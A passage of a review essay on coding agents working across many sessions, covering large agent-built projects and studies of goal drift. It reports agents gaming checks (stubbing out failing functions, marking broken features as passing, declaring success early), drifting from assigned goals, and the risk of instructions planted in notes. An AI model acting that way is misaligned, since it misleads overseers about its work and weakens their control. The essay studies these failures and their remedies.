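Much of the gain may come from the extra coding practice. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained model with its compactions ignored, it solved fewer tasks, so compaction also contributed, mostly when the budget per task was small. The original model almost never compacted early when the researchers only told it the rules. This suggests that a model may need training to recognize a good moment for a clean start, or a harness that decides for it.

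### Does the route to the requirements matter?

An old conversation may also contain requirements that the user has since changed. An agent that continues it has to work out which still apply, whereas an agent in a fresh session can be given one clear statement of the current requirements. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents write equally correct code when they receive the same requirements in different ways.

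The study used five tasks built from real pull requests. In one, from the project Tracecat, a program looks up secrets such as passwords. It must raise an error if a required secret is missing and return a default value if an optional one is missing. One version of the request stated both rules at once. In another, the user first asked for the old behaviour and then replaced it with the two rules. Other versions repeated the request, split it over several messages, or added a temporary requirement and then withdrew it.

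In every run, the agent saw the entire conversation before it began and started from an unmodified copy of the project. The experiment covered seven models, each in two harnesses. The direct request led to correct code in 78.8% of runs and the four indirect versions in 78.7%, so on average the indirect versions worked about as well.

Individual results were less stable. The researchers grouped runs by task, model, harness and repetition. The direct request succeeded in 100 complete groups, but in 35 of those, at least one of the four indirect versions failed. Wu and colleagues conclude that success on a clear request doesn't guarantee success when the same requirements are given in another way.

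But each group included four indirect runs, any of which could fail, and agents don't always produce the same result twice. If every indirect run had failed at random one time in ten, about 34 of the 100 groups would have contained a failure. The version that merely repeated the request failed most often, in 19 groups, even though it contained no outdated requirement to confuse the agent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that randomness remains. Running the direct request five times in each group would show how many failures are due to randomness.

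The study gives little reason to abandon a conversation just because the user changed their mind. But its exchanges were short, and it doesn't cover code that the agent wrote under the old requirements. That code would still be in the project after the user withdrew the request, whether they resumed the session or started a new one.

### Weighing rediscovery against a clean start

Continuing the old conversation makes the most sense when the agent knows something important that isn't on disk, such as a diagnosis it hasn't acted on yet or a test failure it has just seen. Good notes reduce how much of this a new session loses, but an agent can't always tell which details will matter in the next session.

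Rediscovery also slows short jobs more, because a few dozen extra steps can double the length of a small repair but would hardly matter in a session of several hours. The original delta session with GPT-5.6 Sol compared its program with the reference 1,278 times in 20 hours. The fresh sessions that followed took the lead within their first hour, even though they had to read up on the project.

The cost in money is easier to estimate. Every request includes the whole conversation, but providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, new text cost five to six times as much as cached text, but cached text still made up 78% of the bill for one model without compaction. Suppose an agent drops a conversation of 150,000 tokens and reads 50,000 tokens of files to catch up. The reading costs as much as 250,000 to 300,000 cached tokens, but each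 later request is 100,000 tokens shorter, so the savings cover the cost of the reading after about three requests. This estimate leaves out the text the model writes while it catches up. Compaction would save much of the same money without a new session.

A clean start is therefore most useful when a session has saved its work and is no longer making progress. Signs that it has stalled include repeated edits to the same code, checks that reuse the same inputs, and a list of open items that has shrunk to one minor point. None of these studies found a benefit from interrupting a session that is still solving new problems, and the agent would lose whatever it hadn't written down.

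## What happens to a project built over many sessions?

A fresh session starts without the old conversation but with all the old code, including its mistakes. The experiments so far follow a project through only a handful of handovers, so the best evidence about hundreds of sessions comes from four large projects that their builders described in 2026. All four builders work for companies that sell coding agents, so it helps that outsiders have examined some of the results.

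### A C compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in Rust. Carlini wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, a very large C program.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran in a loop like Huntley's, each in its own container with its own copy of the repository. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. On average, each session cost about $10 and produced about 50 lines of finished code.

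No agent directed the others. A session claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two sessions claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and the second session had to choose another. After finishing, the session merged the other agents' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file. Sessions usually took the "next most obvious" problem. The prompt included an instruction to keep README and progress files up to date, and a session stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

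Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined. He also adapted the tests to the agents' limited context windows. The tests printed a few lines and wrote the rest to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when something broke, but the samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

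The agents could easily work in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, a single build that passes or fails as a whole. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the remainder, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. This let each agent look for a different fault.

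The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It builds a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The code it generates runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off, and its own assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of compilation, are still buggy. It also uses GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own version of that code takes up over 60 KB and the limit is 32 KB.

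Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with a system that tested every commit and enforced the results more strictly. He doesn't report how much this helped, but he writes that when he later tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke things. He concludes that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

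Agents in new sessions also kept writing functions that the project already had. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates and another to criticize the design and restructure the code. He considers the resulting code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

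### A web browser that agents wrote in a week

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, announced in January 2026 that its agents had built a web browser called FastRender. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the chief executive as saying that it "kind of works". Lin, the engineer behind the browser, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in about 1,000 files.

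In the second account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes two early setups that failed. In the first, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a detailed plan, and Lin repeatedly told it to keep going. It lost track of its work and declared success far too early. Lin then ran many agents of equal rank, which claimed tasks in one shared file. They held the file's lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents achieved about as much as one to three. They also avoided hard tasks in favour of small, safe changes.

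Carlini's agents also had no leader, but their locks worked, probably partly because each claim on a task was a separate file, so no agent had to wait for access to a shared one. Each session could also see from his failing tests what remained to be done, whereas Lin's agents had to work that out from a half-built browser.

To address this, Lin split planning from coding. Planner agents study the code, create tasks and start subplanners for large areas. A worker agent completes one task in its own copy of the repository, then writes a handoff that covers what it did, its concerns and any departures from the task. The planner that requested the work receives the handoff and decides what comes next. The system prompts encouraged agents to challenge earlier assumptions and to keep rewriting their notes file instead of adding to it. Lin found that the system still needed periodic fresh starts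 to counter "drift and tunnel vision", the same weakness that the resumed delta session had.

*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. The repository included the official specifications for web pages, styles and JavaScript, which the agents often referred to in their code comments. The agents could also compare screenshots of their pages with reference images.

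Lin allowed the agents to commit code with small errors. When he required every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents tried to repair it at once and got in each other's way. He says that without this requirement, errors lasted only a few commits, and their number stayed small and steady. He suggests that such a project needs a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release.

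### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after the announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code didn't compile. The compiler stopped with 34 errors, and embedding-shapes found that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly.

Lin's tolerance for errors may explain this. If hundreds of agents each make occasional brief mistakes, at least one mistake is nearly always present. But if no past version compiles, agents in later sessions can't search the history with `git bisect`, and neither agents nor people have a working version to return to.

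By 23 January the browser was running. Lin showed Willison the GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN websites in it, all usable but a little slow. JavaScript was off because one agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine that runs it. Willison's notes from a few days earlier, reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describe a garbled tab name and a huge plus sign beside a button on Google's home page.

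Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company has measured. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star system. The architecture scored 2.1 because its parts depend heavily on one another, so a change in one is likely to affect others. The company sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding problems. It also compares FastRender with software that people maintain, and it didn't test whether a low score slows agents down. In Trivedi and Schmitt's study, an agent used only 7% fewer tokens on tidier code, but the messy repositories in that study may have been much better than FastRender.

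Willison put the project at about 1.6 million lines in January, and Software Improvement Group counted over three million in February. They may have counted different snapshots or files. Software Improvement Group also cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

The number of lines of code is a poor measure of progress. After criticizing Cursor, embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent to build another browser. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it has 20,000 lines, displays ordinary web pages and uses no outside Rust libraries. It has about an eightieth as much code as FastRender, though it probably does much less than FastRender was meant to do, and a person guided the agent throughout.

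### Early decisions that stayed

Some of FastRender's problems began with choices that nobody had specified. The agents had instructions to build a browser from scratch, but they copied in Taffy, a page layout library, and kept modifying their copy. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because other agents hadn't finished building one. Lin told Willison he believed the agent meant this to be temporary.

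The architecture was a larger problem. The first version of the browser had no JavaScript, and Lin writes that its structure couldn't be extended into a full browser. He blames his initial instructions, which the agents followed. Each new piece of code made the structure harder to change.

In a later run, with new instructions that named the libraries they must not use, the agents did divide the program into many independent packages. This left the repository badly broken, but they restored it to working code within a few days and then spent far less time waiting for it to compile. An early mistake in the architecture can therefore be reversed, but this run doesn't show that the agents would have questioned the structure without revised instructions.

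### The port of Bun to Rust

In May 2026, agents translated Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun had suffered from recurring crashes and memory leaks. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, while the Rust compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team would have needed a full year to translate its 535,496 lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025 and whose Claude Code depends on it.

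Two documents kept the work consistent. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude recorded the result in `PORTING.md`. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and listed the results in `LIFETIMES.tsv`. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

After that, lists of failures supplied the tasks:

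- The agents first translated every file. None of the new code worked yet.
- The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. The harness sorted them by package and divided them among 64 agents.
- Next came the crashes that occurred when Bun's individual commands ran.
- Last came the failing tests. Two days after the first run of the full test system, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23, and on 14 May all tests passed on all six platforms.

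Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw the changed lines but not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a system library to close a connection. The library closes it slightly later, but Rust freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found the error.

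When told to get every package to compile, the agents also took shortcuts. They replaced functions with errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to defend it, and reports that the shortcuts stopped within hours. He generally fixed the instructions rather than the code, so the agents wouldn't repeat a mistake in the next thousand files. This was the most closely supervised of the three projects, since he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days.

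In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that passing the test suite isn't enough reason to trust a million lines of code that no person has reviewed, because the same tests missed all the bugs in the Zig version. Kelley leads the Zig project and had fallen out with Bun's team, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Passing the tests shows that the Rust version works in the cases they cover, and some of the old bugs were outside those cases.

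Sumner answers that the Rust compiler covers part of that gap. That coverage is complete only for safe Rust, and the port copies Zig's structure so closely that it needs a lot of code marked unsafe, which Sumner plans to reduce over time. The compiler had not caught the connection error that the reviewer later found.

The new version is in wide use. In July, Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code program and found a preview of the next Bun version along with the names of 563 Rust source files. That shows Anthropic trusted the port enough to ship it, but not how many new bugs came with it.

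### How much the existing tests and programs contributed

Each of the three projects had something outside it that could judge the work, though the amount varied.

| | Bun port | C compiler | FastRender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What existed beforehand | The whole program in another language, and its tests | Compiler test suites, GCC, and many C programs to build | Written specifications and reference images |
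| How an agent knew what to do next | The next compiler error or failing test | The next failing test or program that didn't build | A planner's task |
| How it ended | In use inside Claude Code | Passes most tests but can't replace GCC | Loads some websites, without JavaScript when shown |

The projects with more to check the agents' work against ended closer to a usable product. Three cases can't establish the cause, because the models, budgets and amount of supervision also differed. Bun was also the easiest task in one respect, since the agents could translate each file without designing anything. Willison had predicted that existing test suites, which he called "the cheat code", would make a browser much easier for agents to build.

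Test scores can also overstate a project's quality when agents use the same tests to guide their work. Carlini's agents chose their tasks from the failing tests, so a 99% pass rate on those suites partly reflects their work through that list. On NL2Repo, where the tests are hidden from agents, the strongest agents passed fewer than 40% of them on average, according to a figure Lyu and colleagues cite from the benchmark's developers. That evaluation used older models.

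Agents tended to neglect requirements that nobody had turned into a check. Lin had assumed the agents would keep the browser reasonably fast, but they did so only after he gave them explicit instructions and enforced time limits. They also wrote code that leaked memory or froze, and they often missed these problems, which a person using the browser would notice.

### A codebase that copies itself

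The fourth project had no earlier program to imitate and no outside tests. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built under a rule that no person may write code. The repository was empty in late August 2025. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, the documentation and the first AGENTS.md, starting from a few existing templates. After five months the repository held about a million lines from roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first and seven by the end. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

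The experiments on precedent don't cover an agent reading code that earlier sessions of the same agent wrote. The closest account is from Lopopolo, who reports that Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, and that over time this inevitably makes the code drift from what the team wants.

At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up by hand, but they couldn't keep pace with the agents. They then wrote down "golden principles", such as using the project's shared helper functions instead of writing new ones, and checking the form of incoming data so that agents don't build on a wrong guess. Background Codex tasks regularly search the code for violations, update a file of quality grades and propose small repairs. An engineer can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and the repairs then merge automatically. Lopopolo aims to catch a bad pattern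 within a day, so that other sessions don't copy it for weeks.

The team treats its documents the same way. Its first AGENTS.md was one large manual, which crowded the task out of the context window and soon filled with outdated rules that agents couldn't tell from current ones. The team cut it to about 100 lines that point to a folder containing design documents, plans with logs of progress and decisions, and a list of known weaknesses in the code. An agent runs regularly to find documents that no longer match the code and propose corrections.

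When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automatic check. For example, code in one layer of the program may use only certain other layers, and a check rejects any change that breaks this rule. The error message explains how to fix the change, so an agent that breaks the rule learns about it then, even if it never opened the document that states the rule.

Lopopolo gives no figures on how far poor patterns spread before or after the clean-up began, so the clean-up's effect is unknown. He also admits that the team doesn't know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

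### How an error becomes permanent

The household expenses program from earlier shows how the separate effects can combine. Session 2 stored expenses in a variable, so they vanished whenever the server restarted, and it marked the entry as passing. Suppose the project goes on like this:

1. Session 5 adds monthly budgets. It looks at how the program stores expenses and stores budgets the same way. There are now two examples of the faulty method.
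2. Session 6 writes more tests. It derives them from what the program does, and one of them starts the server and checks that the list of expenses is empty.
3. Session 7 describes the project in CLAUDE.md and includes the line "Keep all data in memory."
4. Session 8 gets a complaint from the user that expenses disappear.

Session 8 could store the data in a file, but this would break a test, violate an instruction and be inconsistent with the rest of the program. The session has no memory of how any of these came about, so the fault looks deliberate. The agent might conclude that the user has misunderstood the program, or it might save only expenses and leave budgets as they are.

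The first and third steps follow from experiments covered earlier, in which agents copied nearby code but followed written rules when the two conflicted. The second is a guess about how agents write tests for existing code, though an agent that can't ask anyone what the program should do has little to go on besides the code itself.

Errors that a tool reports rarely last through many sessions. Every agent on FastRender saw the compiler's error messages, and Lin found that such errors disappeared within a few commits. The architecture that couldn't support a full browser produced no error message and lasted until a new run replaced it. The empty functions in the Bun port would have compiled, and only a rule for the reviewers kept them out. Duplicate helper functions in Carlini's compiler and OpenAI's product all worked, so they caused no test failures.

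This may also be why the two builders report different trends. Lin saw a steady rate of errors, but he was mostly describing typos and mismatches that the compiler reports at once. Carlini saw more broken features as his compiler grew, perhaps because each change to a larger program can break more existing behaviour. Neither published counts of errors or broken features over time.

### Which remedies have been measured

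The builders adopted several remedies, and experiments have tested a few similar ones.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Warn the agent about bugs in existing code | The harm from insecure examples fell, but so did the benefit from secure ones (Sun and colleagues) |
| Tell the agent to follow the code when documents disagree with it | Choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% (Xu and Wu) |
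| Ask for a review | Agents found about 70% of the flaws they had copied when asked (Sun and colleagues) |
| Give stuck code to a fresh session | Four sessions each found an old faulty check within 38 minutes (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Test every commit | In use on the C compiler, where new work still broke old features |
| Clean up regularly | In use at OpenAI, without published figures |

The first three tests each measured a single session, and the fourth followed a few. None tracked how one error spreads through a long project, which a regular clean-up is meant to stop. A direct test would add one poor helper function early in a project, run the same 50 tasks with and without the clean-up, and count the function's copies after each task. It would also have to record how often the clean-up itself broke something.

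Review has the best support of the remedies the builders used, because agents clearly can recognise many of their own mistakes. Sumner's reviewers had an advantage over the agents in that experiment, since they hadn't written the code and couldn't see the writer's reasons for it. But they judged each change against the old Zig code and a porting guide that Sumner had read himself. In the expenses program, a reviewer using the same method would compare the budget page with the expenses page and find that they agree.

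The Bun port and the restructured browser also suggest a more drastic remedy, replacing the code. A rewrite that once took a year took 11 days, so a team could consider discarding a structure that earlier sessions got wrong. Software Improvement Group doubts that a team could regenerate a system like FastRender whenever it needed changes, because each new version would be expensive, need a fresh security review, and be hard to test with its parts so entangled. Bun avoided the testing problem because its tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and worked on the Rust version without being rewritten. Sumner deliberately kept Bun's architecture, so the port removed one class of memory errors but kept any design mistakes in the Zig version.

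## Can a goal persist when no session remembers it?

Nearly 2,000 sessions worked on Carlini's C compiler, and none had any memory of the others. From outside, the project still looked like the work of one developer who spent two weeks trying to get the compiler to build Linux. More generally, a series of separate sessions may be able to act like one agent with a lasting aim because each session reads the same files.

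The claim concerns behaviour, so it can be tested without knowing what goes on inside the model. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals when that leads to useful predictions. By this standard, a project has a lasting goal if the agent keeps choosing work that serves the same end across sessions, even after unexpected events.

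The model can't store a goal between sessions. *Position* (2025), a paper on what language model agents are, points out that the underlying models are stateless, which makes it doubtful that an agent persists over time. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), such agents keep their control state in the engineered software around the model. A coding agent's goal can therefore be stored only in the harness or the project folder.

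### Prompt, file or code

Suppose the user of the household expenses page wants it to work without an internet connection. A new session could learn this in three ways:

- **Repeated prompt:** the harness starts every session with the request for an expenses page that works offline.
- **Written file:** the prompt only asks the agent to continue the project, but a specification or task list requires the page to work offline.
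- **Code alone:** the prompt is equally general and no document mentions the requirement. The folder contains local copies of all the fonts and scripts, and a half-written function that saves expenses in the browser.

A goal can persist without memory if the harness repeats it in every session's prompt. If the goal is written in a file, it persists only if each session reads the file and nobody changes it. If there is only code, each session has to infer the goal from what earlier sessions built.

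A session could finish a half-written function without recovering the project's goal. In an app meant to work offline, for example, it might complete the function and then add a map of local shops that needs a connection. To test whether the goal has persisted, researchers need to give the session a new decision where the goal favors one option and the existing code doesn't settle the choice.

Most of the projects and experiments covered so far stated the aim in words.

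| Project or experiment | What every session received | What it could also read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 harness | General instructions for working through the list | A task list with over 200 features |
| Huntley's loop | The same prompt, pointing to the plan and specifications | The plan and specifications |
| C compiler | The same prompt | Progress files and failing tests |
| FastRender workers | A task from a planner | Official web specifications |
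| Fresh sessions on ProgramBench | The full task text | Notes from earlier sessions |
| Takeover experiment | The original task | Notes or a log, in three of four conditions |

The ProgramBench chains are the closest of these to a controlled test of sessions with no memory of earlier ones. But Lyu and colleagues start each run with the benchmark's task text, so the chains can't show what a session would do with only the code.

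### What a trail can replace

Some evidence from a much simpler setting suggests that traces can substitute for memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier one occurred. For example, a reader who folds the corner of a page can later infer from the fold that she once saw the page unfolded. The paper proves that when an agent's history contains an artifact, a history with one observation fewer predicts the next observation equally well.

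One test of the idea used simple learning programs that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Programs that could see the shortest path did better with 16 adjustable weights per action than programs without a path did with 64. In another version, each program left its own fading trail. Programs were not rewarded for leaving or following a trail, but those with one generally did better. The difference was statistically significant at only one of the five sizes tested.

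The trail replaced some of the programs' memory of where to go, but their aim came from a reward for reaching the goal. That reward stayed the same throughout, much like a prompt that a harness repeats. Files in a repository are also less dependable than a folded page. In the expenses project, the mark `true` showed only that a session had changed the mark, not that the expenses page saved anything.

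### An assigned goal under pressure

Other experiments give an agent an explicit goal and study what makes it depart from that goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two.

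In one setting, the agent received news articles and emails that favored the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of its budget that went to the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly.

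In a harder setting, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and return to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Agents drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were worse at selling the shares they had bought in the first phase than at buying the right new ones.

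To find what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell old shares. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated nonsense, and drift increased with the number of these replies. They conclude that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations supporting this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

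### Taking over a weaker agent's transcript

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading task with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without extended reasoning. Its drift score can fall again if an agent recovers. When the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in the wrong stocks.

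Under direct pressure for 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift. The researchers then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for 10 steps. The system prompt still told the agent to maximize profit.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Results for most models varied considerably across the 10 repetitions, so a model that resisted the inherited transcript once might not do so again.

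Menon and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini work toward low emissions for 32 steps, then continue for 10 more after the goal changed to profit, before another model took over. In this test, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the other models recognized the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, even though their prompt explicitly told them to reallocate earlier investments too.

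A model's own earlier actions can also keep it pursuing an old goal. In another test, the same model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed the system prompt to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed the change, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

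The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first but was pressured to favour the sickest. Only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over a run under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. Drift measures distance from the assigned goal, whether or not that goal is a good one.

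### From a transcript to a repository

These agents inherited a conversation in a simulated trading task, not a repository. In that sense they were resumed sessions running a different model. A fresh session never sees its predecessor's replies, so it can't continue their pattern in the same way.

The portfolio is a better parallel to the files because, like old code, the shares stayed after the goal changed, and the next agent had to decide whether to replace them. A useful test would give a new agent the inherited portfolio and an empty conversation. The filler experiment by Arike and colleagues came close, because measuring unsold shares requires an agent that still holds some. Drift mostly disappeared there, which suggests that the transcript mattered more than the holdings. But the system prompt still stated the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about a case where only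 the holdings could reveal it.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested goal drift in a codebase in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. A rule in AGENTS.md favoured one value over another, such as reusing a cached login check for speed. Comments in the code favoured the opposite, such as checking the login again before each sensitive operation. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each handled 12 requests in a single session, and the researchers repeated every condition 10 times.

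GPT-5 mini broke the rule favouring speed more often as the session went on, and by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it mostly kept to the rule. Across the three pairs of values, GPT-5 mini and Haiku were much more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported them. Grok, by contrast, sometimes gave up privacy when the comments praised the usefulness of the data.

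This may not be a true exception to the usual pattern, in which a written rule prevails over nearby code, because the comments were written arguments that appealed to values the models probably acquired in training. Several of the rules also required things a careful developer might refuse to do, such as putting passwords in the source code.

Saebo and colleagues didn't use fresh sessions. Restarting after every request would remove the earlier conversation, so it might prevent some of the increase over time. But the comments would still be in the files, along with any code that already broke the rule.

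### Plans that sessions may edit

A goal stored in a file can change whenever a session edits the file. Anthropic's prompt allows only one small change to the task list, while Huntley's and Lin's prompts encourage agents to rewrite their plans or notes.

Suppose that in session 4 of the expenses project, the agent decides the page should handle several currencies and adds this to the plan. In session 5, the agent can't tell the entry from a user request, so it builds a currency menu. In session 6, it finds that the plan and the working feature agree. An idea from one session has become part of the project's aim, although the agent never set out to change the aim.

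Ding and colleagues' survey lists six properties to check in any stored state. Two of them would help here, provenance (where an item came from) and authority (what entitles it to influence an action). A harness could record who requested each entry in the plan and require a person's approval for entries that a session adds. Huntley's fixed specifications already do part of this.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an extreme case of self-set aims. The system prompt tells the agent that it has no task and may do what it wants. The agent runs in cycles, ends each one with a private note to itself, and keeps a store of memories. It can use these to pass an aim of its own to later cycles. But it also receives its full history in every cycle, so the setup can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the conversation.

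A restart can also drop a target that an agent set for itself, as happened on delta, where the loss helped. If the agent that added the JavaScript engine QuickJS to FastRender meant to replace it later, that intention was easier to lose than the engine. Similarly, if a user tells an agent in conversation never to contact the bank's website and nobody writes it down, the next session won't have that instruction.

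### The case for restarts as a safeguard

Restarts also matter for AI safety, where a common worry is that a capable system with its own goal would act to protect that goal from change. If each session ends after a small task and forgets everything, no session lasts long enough to do this.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of highly capable AI typically imagined a single mind pursuing its own ends, and proposed thinking in terms of AI services instead. A later post by Drexler on open agency compares goal-driven agents with "agencies" that divide work among many models. The agents may defend their goals, while the models in an agency receive goals as prompts, work on bounded tasks with limited time and budgets, and write their plans where people can read them.

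*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* continues this argument. Training selects model parameters that perform well on tasks, and nothing in it rewards an individual system for preserving itself. One product may use dozens of models for short jobs, with no single lasting entity behind them. Anthropic's and Huntley's harnesses are similar in that each session handles one feature or item, and a readable list shows what remains.

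The best objection is that what lasts is now stored in the folder. Ding and colleagues explain that designers find resets convenient because, if an agent forgets everything, they only have to check that the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorized. That check isn't enough once stored state can authorize later actions. An attacker could plant an instruction in the notes during one session, and it could take effect in a later session, long after the attacker had gone. Filtering the new session's prompt wouldn't remove it.

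A restart doesn't change the model, so an aim that came from training would return in every session without being stored in a file. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts and left trained ones to future work. The pull towards security in the study by Saebo and colleagues is a mild example of a preference that would return in a new session.

### The case against, and its weak point

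The opposing view is that success on long tasks and goal-directed behaviour go together. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" in a behavioural sense, to describe a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles until it reaches an outcome. The paper accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or the software around them tries to supply such preferences. A harness for long projects supplies them deliberately. On this view, Carlini's loop wanted a working compiler, whichever session was running.

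The same view implies that restarts will offer less protection as harnesses improve. A harness that keeps 2,000 sessions on course removes the limit that forgetting was supposed to impose. Menon and colleagues similarly note that single agents' inability to hold a goal over a long context currently limits the risk from deceptive systems, so agents that resist drift could be more dangerous and harder to correct.

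However, people can inspect an aim in a prompt or a plan in a way they can't inspect an aim inside a model. A person can read Huntley's specifications, change them, and expect the next session to follow the new version. In Xu and Wu's experiment, adding one sentence reversed which source agents followed. None of the projects described here reported an agent defending an old plan against its user.

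That reply depends on the files being honest and complete. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* argues that a written plan isn't enough in any design, because it could be deceptive, and that people should also examine the model's internal activity while it writes. The commenter adds that developers could impose time and budget limits on a single long-lived agent just as well, in which case the protection comes from the limits and restarting only makes the agent forget.

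Restarting clears the transcript, one known source of drift, but not the notes, code or training. How much protection a restart gives therefore depends on who may write to the files that survive. No study has measured this by comparing restarts with and without limits on write access.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have measured how much the code itself contributes to a lasting goal. An experiment could do this by giving fresh sessions the same basic repository and a neutral prompt, such as "Continue the work on this project", and varying the code, the task list and the notes separately. Part of the design could follow Zhu and colleagues, who changed only the code and kept the task fixed. But the prompt would have to leave out the task and the instruction to follow existing conventions.

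The expenses page could have two possible aims, working offline for one person or sharing expenses within a family.

| Part of the folder | Points to offline use | Points to sharing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Half-written function that saves expenses in the browser | Half-written login page | Only the basic page |
| Next open item in the task list | Open the page without a connection | Show an expense to a second user | Add a delete button |
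| Notes | State that the page should work offline | State that a family will share it | Record only what the last session did |

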